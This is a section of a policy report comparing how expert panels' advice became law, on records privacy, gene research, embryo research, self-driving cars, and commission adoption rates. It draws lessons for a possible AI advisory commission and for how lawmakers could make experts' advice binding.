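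Congress extended the law to paper files, which the HEW committee had not asked for, but left out almost all of the private sector, where banks, insurers and credit companies held records on tens of millions of people.

### The privacy commission that had less success

The Privacy Protection Study Commission, a temporary body, began work in 1975. In *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), it judged that agencies' compliance with the Privacy Act was "neither deplorable nor exemplary" and found that the agencies had exaggerated the burden. The budget office had predicted start-up costs of $100 million and annual costs of $200 million to $300 million. It later put the actual figures at about $29 million to start and $37 million for the first year.

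The Privacy Protection Study Commission nevertheless decided against extending the Act to business. It argued that private record keeping varied too much for one set of rules, and that a uniform law would give the government a new role in supervising the flow of information throughout society. It also thought that companies, unlike agencies, had to worry about losing customers. It therefore made separate recommendations for each industry, 162 in all. It accepted voluntary compliance for mailing lists and most employment records, but wanted legal duties for credit, banking, insurance and medical records. Many of these duties could be added to existing laws, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The commission specified how lawmakers should put each recommendation into effect, but did not draft final statutory language.

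Members of Congress introduced some 200 bills that used the commission's recommendations, according to Relyea's *Privacy Protection* (2007). In April 1979 President Carter announced what he called "sweeping proposals" on privacy in his *National Privacy Policy Message to the Congress* (Carter, 1979). His plans would have let people see and copy the reports about them that banks, insurers and loan companies shared with each other, according to Time's *A plan to protect privacy*.

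The bills on insurance and medical records failed in the final days of that Congress in 1980. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reports that strong opposition discouraged further attempts for several years. Most American patients had no federal right to see their own medical records until health privacy rules took effect in 2003.

Relyea's conclusion that Congress did not implement the commission's recommendations is slightly too harsh. The commission had highlighted the case of Mitchell Miller, a businessman whose banks gave his records to Treasury agents without telling him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in them. Congress responded in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally requires federal agencies to notify customers before they obtain bank records. But like the 1974 Act, that law mainly restricts the government.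 Congress was much less willing to limit what insurers and hospitals could do with personal information.

The five principles had a more lasting influence abroad. Fair information practices are now the policy behind many countries' privacy laws (Gellman, 2025, *Fair Information Practices*), and many of those laws cover private companies. So American businesses did end up following versions of the HEW committee's advice when they operated in places such as Europe.

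### Gene research and conditions on grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut pieces of DNA from one organism and join them to the DNA of another. Some of them feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, for instance by putting genes from a cancer virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee of leading researchers publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where the scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

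An advisory committee to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed rules. The rules required laboratories to contain riskier experiments more securely, with sealed rooms for the most hazardous, and to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. They also banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

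The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing before he adopted the rules, which dismayed some of the scientists who had written them. Senator Ted Kennedy had already complained that the participants at Asilomar were making public policy "in private", as *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts. After the hearing, Fredrickson made some changes, mostly to how the rules would be administered, and issued them on 23 June 1976, 16 months after Asilomar.

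Fredrickson acknowledged in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules were guidelines, without the legal force of regulations. They worked because NIH could refuse or withdraw funding. In 1981, for example, it penalised Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the necessary approval. He lost several grants, which can be a heavier punishment than a fine for a university scientist who depends on public funds.

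#### The gap in the private sector

A month after Fredrickson issued the guidelines, Kennedy and his fellow senator Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend them to all federal and private research. Other federal research agencies agreed to apply the guidelines to work they funded or carried out. A committee of those agencies then concluded that covering all research would require a new statute.

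Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, and none became law. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, some of which contained heavy penalties. Supporters of legislation disagreed about whether a federal law should stop cities and states from adopting stricter rules. Meanwhile, the danger began to look smaller. Experts on infectious disease, who were hardly consulted when the guidelines were written, thought the standard laboratory strain of bacteria probably could not cause an epidemic. By 1982, many people believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

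Some local governments, including that of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not wait. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to do the research there, and the city council asked both to suspend the riskier experiments while eight citizens reviewed the matter. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that allowed the work under standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Unlike the NIH guidelines, a city ordinance can bind a company that takes no federal money.

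Grant conditions covered only some privately funded work. NIH later required universities that took its money for this kind of research to follow the guidelines in all such research, including experiments funded by others. This covered privately funded work on campus, but not at drug and biotechnology companies. NIH asked companies to comply voluntarily, but they were reluctant to submit their plans because NIH had limited power to keep trade secrets confidential. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to apply the guidelines using their existing powers.

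Companies had their own reasons to comply. They needed the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a new drug, and an accident could have revived the bills in Congress. But NIH could not inspect their laboratories or punish them, so nobody has a complete record of what they did. The experiments caused no known epidemic, but that is little evidence that the guidelines worked if the experiments were much safer than people had feared.

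Britain closed the same gap without a new act of Parliament. In 1978 ministers used the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 to make regulations requiring anyone planning such experiments, in companies as well as universities, to notify the authorities. The United States might have done something similar if one of its regulators had held equally broad powers over laboratories.

The American guidelines were also slow to change, even though they needed no vote in Congress. Fredrickson admits that they clearly needed revision within six months but were practically frozen for two and a half years. He had included no procedure for changing them. Environmental groups went to court, and the health department held further hearings before it approved a new version, which took effect in January 1979. It exempted many experiments that scientists had come to consider harmless and allowed for continuous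 revision.

By then, Fredrickson thought Congress did not need to try again. He was not neutral, since a statute might have moved control of the research from his agency to a regulator. But his guidelines put precautions in place while the risk was uncertain, and later evidence made them easy to relax. If the evidence had shown greater danger, the government would have had no comparable way to restrain a company that refused to cooperate.

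### Human embryos and the 14-day limit

In July 1978 Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England. Doctors had fertilised an egg outside her mother's body and transferred the embryo to the womb. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study, and no British law dealt specifically with IVF treatment or embryo research. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian.

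The Warnock Committee's report of July 1984 recorded its members' disagreement about embryo research. Three members opposed all research on embryos. Four more would have allowed it only on embryos left over from treatment, so the committee approved creating embryos for research by just nine to seven. Despite this split, the majority proposed precise rules. Researchers could keep a human embryo alive for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and only with a licence from a new statutory authority. Exceeding the limit would be a crime.

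The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a faint line of cells that marks the head-to-tail axis of the body, appears around the fifteenth day. Before then, an embryo can still divide into identical twins, so the committee could argue that no definite individual had begun to develop. This argument did not settle the moral question, since people who believe that life deserves full protection from fertilisation had no reason to accept it. But a limit in days gave Parliament something definite to vote on, and an inspector could check it against laboratory records.

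#### Six years without a statute

Parliament acted almost at once on surrogacy, one of the committee's subjects. In January 1985 newspapers reported that a British woman had been paid to bear a child for an American couple. By July, Parliament had banned commercial surrogacy agencies. The committee had wanted to ban non-profit agencies too, but ministers did not include them.

Legislation on embryo research took much longer because opponents had a realistic chance of banning the research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban it, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. The government consulted again and in 1987 published plans with two alternative clauses, one permitting research and one prohibiting it, so that members of Parliament could vote according to conscience.

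In the meantime, the profession regulated itself. In 1985 the Medical Research Council, which funds British research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It inspected clinics, approved research projects and applied the 14-day limit, but had no legal power to close a clinic that ignored it. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to remind ministers that they had promised a permanent one.

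Researchers had good reason to cooperate, because one scandal could have given Powell's supporters the votes they needed and the Medical Research Council controlled much of their funding. The voluntary authority also gave Parliament several years' experience of how licensing worked. Opinion had shifted by April 1990, when the Commons voted on the two clauses and chose to permit research by 364 votes to 193.

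#### What the 1990 Act kept

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990 and followed the Warnock committee on the main points, including the 14-day limit. A licence cannot authorise anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the Act treats as happening no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. Exceeding the limit can lead to ten years in prison.

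The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which took over from the voluntary body in 1991. It licenses and inspects clinics and laboratories, including private ones, and can suspend or revoke a licence. Prosecutors handle crimes under the Act. The law professor Emma Cave notes that the committee had recommended a body with both executive and advisory powers. The legislation, since amended, is still in place. Warnock told the Progress Educational Trust, in *Meeting Mary Warnock*, that the authority and the 14-day rule were the two best things the committee had done.

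Parliament added some rules of its own. It required clinics to consider the welfare of any child who might be born, "including the need of that child for a father". In 2008 it replaced the need for a father with the need for "supportive parenting".

For its first 25 years the limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. In 2016 two teams kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* records that participants at a conference discussed an extension soon afterwards. The authority can decide which projects to license within the limit, but only Parliament can change it. This protects the 1990 compromise from gradual erosion and means scientists cannot get a longer limit just by persuading other experts.

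### Who answers for a car that drives itself

British road law assumes that a human driver controls each vehicle, and punishes that person for speeding or driving dangerously. When a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat isn't controlling it, which makes it difficult to assign responsibility for a crash. In Arizona in 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, although Uber's software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly.

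The same year, a British government office for automated vehicles asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law. These are permanent public bodies of lawyers who recommend legal reforms. They published three consultation papers, received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings, according to IAAF's *Law Commission publishes report on autonomous vehicles*.

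In January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission jointly proposed a new Automated Vehicles Act. The Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022) explains that the Act would clearly distinguish features that assist a driver, such as adaptive cruise control, from those that drive the car. A regulator would decide which features qualified as self-driving. While one was in use, the person in the driving seat would no longer be responsible for how the car drove. TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers* reports that responsibility would instead rest with the company that provided the system, such as the manufacturer or a software firm.

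Ministers accepted the main recommendations and introduced a bill in November 2023. The Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, 28 months after the report, and the Law Commission's *The Automated Vehicles Bill has completed its passage through Parliament* (2024) confirms that it was based on the joint recommendations. Under the Act, a company must stand behind each authorised vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity". The person who could take the wheel is called the "user-in-charge". An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. Together they divide responsibility as follows:

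| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself | The company, which the regulator can fine or order to fix the fault; the user-in-charge commits no driving offence |
| The car asks the user-in-charge to take over, and the time allowed runs out | The user-in-charge, who is then responsible for the driving |
| The car is uninsured or a child is not wearing a seat belt | The user-in-charge |
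| The car injures someone while driving itself | The insurer compensates the victim, then can claim from whoever was at fault |
| The company hides safety information from the regulator | The company, and in some cases its senior managers, who can face criminal charges |
| A car with no user-in-charge gets into trouble | A licensed operator has to detect the problem and respond, while the company still answers for the driving |

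This arrangement benefits third-party victims most. Somebody hit by a self-driving car can be paid without first proving which software fault caused the accident, because the insurer takes on that dispute. The arrangement is harder on the user-in-charge, who may have only a short time to understand what is happening on the road after looking away from it for an hour.

The Law Commissions thought lawyers could design a system for approving self-driving cars, but they deliberately left ministers to decide how safe the cars had to be, because that was a political judgement about acceptable risk. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than the standard of the average driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Officials still have to turn it into a standard that testers can measure.

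Much of the Act depends on further work by ministers, who must publish the safety principles and make regulations on how a company gets a vehicle authorised, who may hold an operator's licence, how large the fines can be, and which words only sellers of authorised vehicles may use in advertising. When the Act passed, the government said self-driving vehicles might be on the roads by 2026. In June 2025 it announced that the full scheme would start in the second half of 2027, with earlier trials of taxi and bus services under a separate permit. Until companies can get vehicles authorised, the new protection for users-in-charge has no effect, and the person in the driving seat remains the driver in law.

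### What helped advice become law

Governments could turn all of this advice into rules fairly easily because it was specific. The Warnock committee supplied a number, the HEW committee listed what each public notice should contain, and the Law Commissions defined the legal roles that Parliament later adopted. The 1977 privacy commission was just as specific about insurance and medical records, and legislators wrote many bills from its report, but clear proposals were not enough to ensure that the bills passed.

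Who would have to obey the rules also mattered. Congress could name every federal agency, and a British inspector could visit every IVF clinic because there were only a few dozen in the 1980s. Car makers already needed official approval to sell a vehicle. The private record keepers of the 1970s ranged from national insurers to small-town doctors, and any rule covering all of them would have been expensive to enforce. This expense made the record keepers' objections more persuasive, but it does not explain why Congress also failed to regulate the large insurers, which state officials already supervised.

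In Britain a government department commissioned each report and later sponsored the bill. Even so, ministers took more than five years after Warnock to introduce a bill, on a subject that divided their supporters. American departments have less control over legislation. Carter supported privacy laws for business, but Congress did not pass them. The Privacy Act passed largely because Ervin and other senators had investigated government files for years. NIH needed no sponsor in Congress because it could attach conditions to its own grants.

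Public pressure is the hardest of these influences to judge. Watergate clearly helped the Privacy Act pass, but it focused attention on abuses by the government, and the Act did not cover companies. Alarm about gene research led to 12 bills but no statute, because it faded before Congress could agree. In the embryo debate, much of the early pressure was for a ban, which the Warnock committee had advised against. Few members of the public were demanding a law on self-driving cars.

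Both British laws were wanted by the people they regulated. Embryo researchers needed a statute to protect them from a ban, and car companies needed one before they could sell a car that let its owner stop watching the road. American insurers and hospitals could carry on as before if the privacy bills failed, so they had good reason to oppose them. Biologists were in a similar position once they had the NIH guidelines, and they too lobbied against a law.

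## How often and how quickly recommendations become law

The panels on privacy, gene research, embryos and self-driving cars are only a handful, and people tend to remember the ones that led to a famous law. The US government alone has set up more than 200 commissions since 1983, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Several researchers have studied large groups of panels and counted how much of their advice governments acted on. Their results range from about a fifth to about two-thirds, largely because they counted different things.

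### What the large counts found

Thomas Wolanin published the first systematic study in 1975. According to Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Wolanin followed up on 99 American commissions and found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. This test is generous, since a commission with fifty proposals can pass it if the government adopts one. It also counts changes that needed no new law.

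Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He checked whether the government had adopted each commission's main proposals, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The commissions' scores ranged from 1.33, for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces, to 4.61, for the 9/11 Commission, with a median of 2.95.

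According to FDD's summary of his adoption figures, executive-branch commissions created in response to a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented, on average, while those created without a crisis had about 31% fully adopted.

The ratings are less reliable than the adoption figures. Tama had between two and twenty interviews per commission, with a median of six. In Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of Tama's book, Loch Johnson noted that a commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson thought it had brought about many quiet changes inside the agencies. He had worked for Aspin-Brown, so he was not a neutral judge. Aspin-Brown is also the post-Cold War commission that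 Baird cites as a precedent for an AI commission, so one of her two examples of success scored below the median rating.

British public inquiries have a worse record. Ministers set them up after disasters and scandals, usually under a judge. They made 2,625 recommendations between 1990 and 2017, according to figures from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, quoted in *A review of the House of Lords Select Committee Report* (Warwick, 2024). Nobody formally tracked what happened to the recommendations, and parliamentary committees fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries.

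Lawyers for the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, checked what had happened to the recommendations of 29 earlier healthcare inquiries and reviews. They found that authorities had adopted 302 of more than 1,400, about a fifth (McKee, Pannell and Norris, *Public inquiries*, 2025). That figure is a minimum, because the lawyers marked a recommendation as implemented only if they found public evidence. They left the entry blank if the government had rejected the recommendation, if the evidence was too thin, or if the work was unfinished (Thirlwall Inquiry, 2024).

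The Law Commission of England and Wales, which helped design the law on self-driving cars, has done much better. In its latest annual report, it counts 262 law reform reports since 1965 (Law Commission, 2026). Governments have implemented 171 of them (65%) in whole or in part and rejected 31. The 171 include reports that the government has accepted and is still putting into effect.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

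| Sample | Unit counted | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 US commissions | Commission | Government acted on an important recommendation | Roughly half |
| 51 US national security commissions, 1981 to 2006 | Recommendation | Government adopted it | About half after a crisis, about 31% without one |
| 29 British healthcare inquiries and reviews | Recommendation | Public evidence of implementation | About 21% |
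| 262 Law Commission reports, 1965 to 2026 | Report | Implemented at least in part, or under way | 65% |

If the Law Commission counted individual recommendations and ignored unfinished work, its rate would probably fall. It also chooses subjects on which it can succeed. In an account of its methods, the Law Commission (2025) writes that it tries to leave an issue out of a project when the government has a fixed policy on it. During its review of hate crime, many people asked it to add caste to the legal definition of race. It declined, partly because ministers had already decided against a similar change in equality law. Parliament also has a special procedure for the commission's uncontroversial bills, which has been used for twelve of them.

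An inquiry into a hospital scandal has less freedom to avoid difficult subjects. It often has to tell the organisations at fault to spend money and change how they work. The gap between 65% and 21% is therefore weak evidence of who writes better recommendations. Any panel can raise its adoption rate by asking for less, as Japan's AI experts did.

Governments also affect the adoption rate because they choose the panels. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, sponsored a commission on the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut to advance reforms he already favoured. A government may adopt many of such a commission's recommendations even if the commission changed no one's mind.

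Governments also do not always implement the recommendations they accept. British governments accepted six of the Law Commission's reports and then decided not to implement them, and another 25 are waiting. Ministers do not have to reply to a public inquiry, as Ireton (2025) notes in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*.

Governments can undo a recommendation after carrying it out. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to improve the country's defences against cyberattacks, made 82 recommendations in March 2020. FDD, which hosts the commission's successor project, wrote in October 2025 that the government had implemented three-quarters of them. That year's progress report from the same project, Ma (2025), *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, found that only 35% were fully implemented, down from 48% a year earlier. Nearly a quarter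 of the finished recommendations no longer counted as fully implemented. The total rises to 69% if one includes the 34% that were close to completion, and to 86% if one also includes the 17% that were on track.

A simple count also treats every recommendation as equally important. Suppose an AI panel makes ten recommendations, and someone divides 100 points among them by how much each would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

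| Recommendation | Number | Points each | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or report something | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Let outsiders test models before release | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Let a regulator stop a release | 1 | 20 | 0 |

The legislature has adopted 80% of the recommendations, but these carry only 40% of the points. A second legislature that adopted just the last two would score 20% by count and 60% by importance. The points are a matter of judgement, and somebody who thinks disclosure matters most would assign them differently. The points also leave out how the measures interact, since outside checks make published reports more credible.

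### Did the 9/11 Commission cause the law that followed?

Even if every recommendation became law, that would not prove that panels cause laws. A panel might change lawmakers' minds, or it might give political cover to people who already wanted a law but feared the blame. Or a crisis might lead to both the panel and the law, in which case the law would have passed anyway.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If panels persuade, opponents should change their minds because of new evidence or ideas. If panels provide political cover, old proposals should suddenly become safe to support. If the crisis alone produces the laws, they should follow whether or not a panel has reported, and two panels on the same crisis should have similar success.

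A crisis can lead to legislation without a commission. Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government new counterterrorism powers. Reorganising the intelligence agencies took much longer. In December 2002, a joint inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees recommended a single director of national intelligence. Some of its members dissented harshly, the proposals won little public support, and Congress did not create the post at the time.

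The 9/11 Commission made the same proposal in July 2004, this time unanimously. President George W. Bush and the leaders of the intelligence committees opposed its reforms at first, but strong public support shifted the debate in the reforms' favor (Tama, 2011, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*). Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on 17 December, less than five months after the report.

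The same attacks and the same central proposal led to a law in one case but not the other, which is good evidence that the crisis alone does not explain the law. But the comparison is imperfect because other things had changed by 2004. In January, the head of the American search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq told Congress he had found no evidence of them, a second great embarrassment for the intelligence agencies. There was also a presidential election in November.

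The commission does not seem to have persuaded many people with new ideas. The proposal for a national intelligence director dated back to at least 1971, and Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice-chair, had publicly endorsed it before the commission started work. Tama, who is generally enthusiastic about commissions, writes in his reply to reviewers that they often put "a veneer of bipartisan credibility" over existing ideas. Some reforms were also already under way, with agencies following the Markle Foundation's plan for sharing intelligence.

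The commission therefore contributed mostly by providing political cover, which no one would have sought without the crisis. Even so, Congress weakened its main proposal, although the commission had the highest rating in Tama's study. After the Defense Department complained, Congress gave the new director much less control over budgets and staff than the commission had wanted.

The less famous Robb-Silberman Commission is better evidence that a panel can change policy by itself. Bush created it in February 2004, mainly to relieve the political pressure over Iraq's missing weapons. In March 2005 it made 74 proposals, including combining several divisions of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) into a national security service and reorganising part of the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the first of these, and Justice Department officials were divided over the second. Officials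 told Tama that the White House had not considered changes on this scale before the commission reported. Bush overruled the objections, and both reforms were in place within a year.

These officials could be wrong about what would have happened otherwise, but their accounts agree, and some came from agencies that had resisted the changes.

### Which conditions seem to help

A crisis has the strongest support. It made adoption more likely in Tama's statistical tests, and the political scientist Amy Zegart found that governments did little with the advice of twelve commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the 2001 attacks. (She used a stricter test than Tama, requiring implementation as well as adoption, which accounts for part of the difference between their conclusions.)

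A panel can also report before a crisis. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman based a bill on the proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, 22 months after the report and just within Tama's two-year limit.

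Tama also found that commissions did better if the executive branch created them or if they had a narrow task. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 51 commissions in one country on one subject, and because presidents may create commissions when they already intend to act. The 9/11 Commission had neither advantage, since Congress created it and gave it a broad task. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission also had neither, and it was not responding to a particular crisis.

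Most other advice on how to run a panel relies on case studies and participants' memories. Unanimity probably helps, but more than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied were unanimous, so it cannot be enough to get recommendations adopted. The staff of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission attribute their success to drafting legislation. They turned 54 of their 82 recommendations into draft text, and Congress put 22 provisions into a defence act nine months after the report. The timing was also lucky, because the pandemic had disrupted lobbying and legislators who needed material for the act found the commission's text ready to use.

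Experts disagree about whether a panel should make only a few recommendations. Past British inquiries have made anywhere from 8 to 290, and Ireton concludes from them that governments are more likely to act on a few focused ones. Tama found no clear evidence of this in his data. He thinks a panel can make many recommendations if it draws attention to the most important.

Evidence conflicts on whether sitting legislators should be members, as they would be in Baird's AI commission. People who worked on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission thought its serving subcommittee chairs made a great difference. President Obama's 2010 commission on the federal deficit included 12 members of Congress, and only 11 of its 18 members supported the final proposals. Tama considers that split predictable because the legislators faced their usual party pressures. The parties had few established positions on cybersecurity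 at the time, but many on taxes and spending. Only one Republican is behind any of the three main federal AI bills, so an AI commission might fare more like the deficit commission.

Most of these panels, like the National Security Commission on AI, advised governments on how to organise themselves, so the same conditions may not apply to rules that impose costs on companies. Tama observes that the deficit commission faced stronger opposition because its proposals affected people's standard of living.

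### How long it takes

The table gives dates for five panels whose subjects ended up in a statute. The numbers in brackets are months since the previous step, counted from calendar month to calendar month.

| Panel | Appointed | Reported | Statute | First main duties in force | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI panel | September 2024 | June 2025 (9) | September 2025 (3) | January 2026 (4) | 16 |
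| US committee on computer records | Early 1972 | July 1973 (about 17) | December 1974 (17) | September 1975 (9) | About 43 |
| EU expert group on AI | June 2018 | April 2019 (10) | June 2024 (62) | February 2025 (8) | 80 |
| Warnock committee on embryos | July 1982 | July 1984 (24) | November 1990 (76) | August 1991 (9) | 109 |
| British review of automated vehicles | March 2018 | January 2022 (46) | May 2024 (28) | Planned for the second half of 2027 (38 to 43) | 112 to 117 |

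The EU figure is for the first prohibitions in the AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses, which draw more on the expert group's work, will not apply until December 2027, 114 months after the group's appointment.

Experts caused little of the delay in the EU, where they took 10 of the 80 months. The Warnock committee took 24 of 109 months. In both cases, most of the time passed between the report and the statute, so a faster panel would have made little difference. The automated vehicle review was an exception because it held three rounds of consultation before its final report. California was quick partly because its legislature had already passed one AI safety bill and was working on another when the panel reported.

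These five cases make lawmaking look faster and more certain than it is, because the table leaves out less successful panels. Examples include the American privacy commission of 1977 and Brazil's panel of jurists, whose AI bill was still not law after 46 months.

The longer the process takes, the more likely it is that the people who asked for advice will have left office. British public inquiries took two and a half years on average to publish a final report, according to Institute for Government research described in *Cabinet Office urged to set up a permanent public inquiries unit* (Rutter, 2017). Inquiries have since become longer. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London lasted seven years, during which Britain had five prime ministers and the responsible department had seven secretaries of state.

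Elections can delay even uncontroversial bills. A bill to implement the Law Commission's advice on arbitration fell when the prime minister called the 2024 election. The next government reintroduced it that July, and the law took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the UK government's report on implementation. Other delays have been far longer. In 2016, the Law Commission recommended protection for people who pay into Christmas savings clubs, and the rules came into force in January 2026.

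### How much AI changes in the meantime

Frontier models change a great deal over such periods. In 2026, about six months passed between OpenAI's first model rated "high" for hacking ability and one that might be "Critical". California's panel took longer than that to write its report. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that, in controlled tests, the length of the hacking tasks the best models can complete without help doubles over months rather than years, and that the pace may be increasing.

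If task length doubled every six months, it would grow about sixfold in the 16 months California needed and about ten-thousandfold in the 80 months the EU needed. Few trends continue that long, so the second figure is only an illustration, but it gives some idea of why experts who met in 2018 could not have written adequate rules for the models of 2025.

Panels can shorten their own part of the process by giving advice in stages, as the National Security Commission on AI did. Ireton notes that interim recommendations let an inquiry respond to urgent risks before it finishes, but can be incomplete or misdirected if there is still little evidence. They also work poorly when the issues are closely connected. An AI panel could probably recommend incident reporting early, since that requires little agreement about how dangerous models are. Advice on when to stop a release would be harder to separate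 from the panel's other work, because it depends on which tests the panel trusts and how much risk it thinks the public should accept.

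## Can experts be given the power to bind?

Expert advice usually has no effect unless a legislator or minister takes it up. A legislature can change this by deciding in advance what happens to the advice. It can require a minister to respond by a deadline, let proposals take effect unless somebody rejects them, or attach a legal duty directly to the experts' conclusions.

### Making a minister answer

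In 1972 the American press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act, *Public Law 93-348* (US Congress, 1974), which created a commission on the protection of human research subjects. Exactly five of its eleven members had to have done such research themselves, which gave researchers substantial influence but not a majority.

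The act set out what the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had to do with the commission's main recommendations:

1. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, publish it and invite comments.
2. Within 180 days of publication, decide whether the proposed action is appropriate.
3. If it is not, publish the decision with adequate reasons.
4. If it is, act as quickly as feasible.

The secretary could still reject the advice, but he could not quietly ignore it. He already had the power to carry out most of it, because his department funded much of the country's medical research and could attach conditions to its grants.

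The deadlines worked less well in practice. The commission dated its report on institutional review boards, the local committees that approve experiments on people, 1 September 1978. The department published it on 30 November in *Protection of Human Subjects* (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1978) and said it intended to issue final rules after considering the comments. It issued them in January 1981, 28 months after the report's date. The department took longer to act on other recommendations. A successor commission urged prompt action on those about children and people with mental disabilities (Department of Health and Human Services, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 1983). The department finalized the rules on children in 1983 but never finalized those on people in mental institutions.

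The commission's advice on research involving living human fetuses became law much faster. Congress had barred the secretary from funding most such research until the commission made its recommendations, which were due within four months. The commission reported in May 1975, and the department issued rules that August. Researchers who wanted their grants back had reason to hope for a quick report. An AI law could copy this by restricting some activity, such as publishing the weights of the most capable models, until a panel has advised on it. But legislators would have to pass the restriction first, and AI companies would fight that harder than a request for advice.

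The 1974 act also gave some experts a veto. Institutions that applied for research grants had to set up review boards, and under the department's regulations a board could refuse to approve an experiment. The commission endorsed this system because it thought investigators should not be the only judges of their own work. As with the rules on gene research, this power depended on federal money, which AI companies do not need in the same way.

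Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 combines a duty to respond with a binding target. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a five-year cap on the country's greenhouse gas emissions, called a "carbon budget". Ministers must consider its advice before they ask Parliament to approve a budget. If they choose a different level, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament each year on progress, and the government must reply by 15 October.

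Ministers set the first six budgets at or close to the level the committee recommended. A budget binds the government once Parliament approves it, and campaigners can go to court over it. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court found that ministers' plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful. But the budgets do not bind companies, so ministers need other laws to make a power station or an airline cut its emissions. The committee's advice on particular policies has had less effect than its advice on budget levels, since ministers can reject it in a written reply and still comply with the act.

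### Letting proposals take effect unless Congress objects

American legislators generally agreed in the 1980s that the military had too many bases, but each of them wanted to keep the ones at home. A 1977 law had made closures so slow and so easy to contest that the Pentagon closed almost no major bases for a decade. Congress got around its own resistance by handing the choice to a commission, first in 1988 and then under a law of 1990 that worked as follows:

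1. The defence secretary proposed a list of bases to close, using published criteria.
2. An independent commission, whose members the president nominated and the Senate confirmed, held hearings and could change the list.
3. The president accepted or rejected the whole list. He could send it back once for changes, and if he never approved it, the process ended.
4. Congress then had 45 days to reject the whole list by passing a resolution, which the president could veto.
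5. If Congress did not reject the list, the defence secretary had to carry it out.

Legislators could not amend the list of closures to save a single base, and rejecting the list meant reopening every closure decision in the country. In 2005 the House of Representatives voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to reject the list. Congress has never blocked a list, and the five rounds from 1988 to 2005 closed about 120 major bases.

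The commission used its independence in 2005, when it took a submarine base in Connecticut and a naval shipyard in Maine off the Pentagon's closure list. But it could not guarantee that the closures were good value, and the cost of carrying out that round rose from an expected $21 billion to about $35 billion. Congress has since refused the Pentagon's requests for another round, so legislators can also defeat this kind of commission by refusing to convene it.

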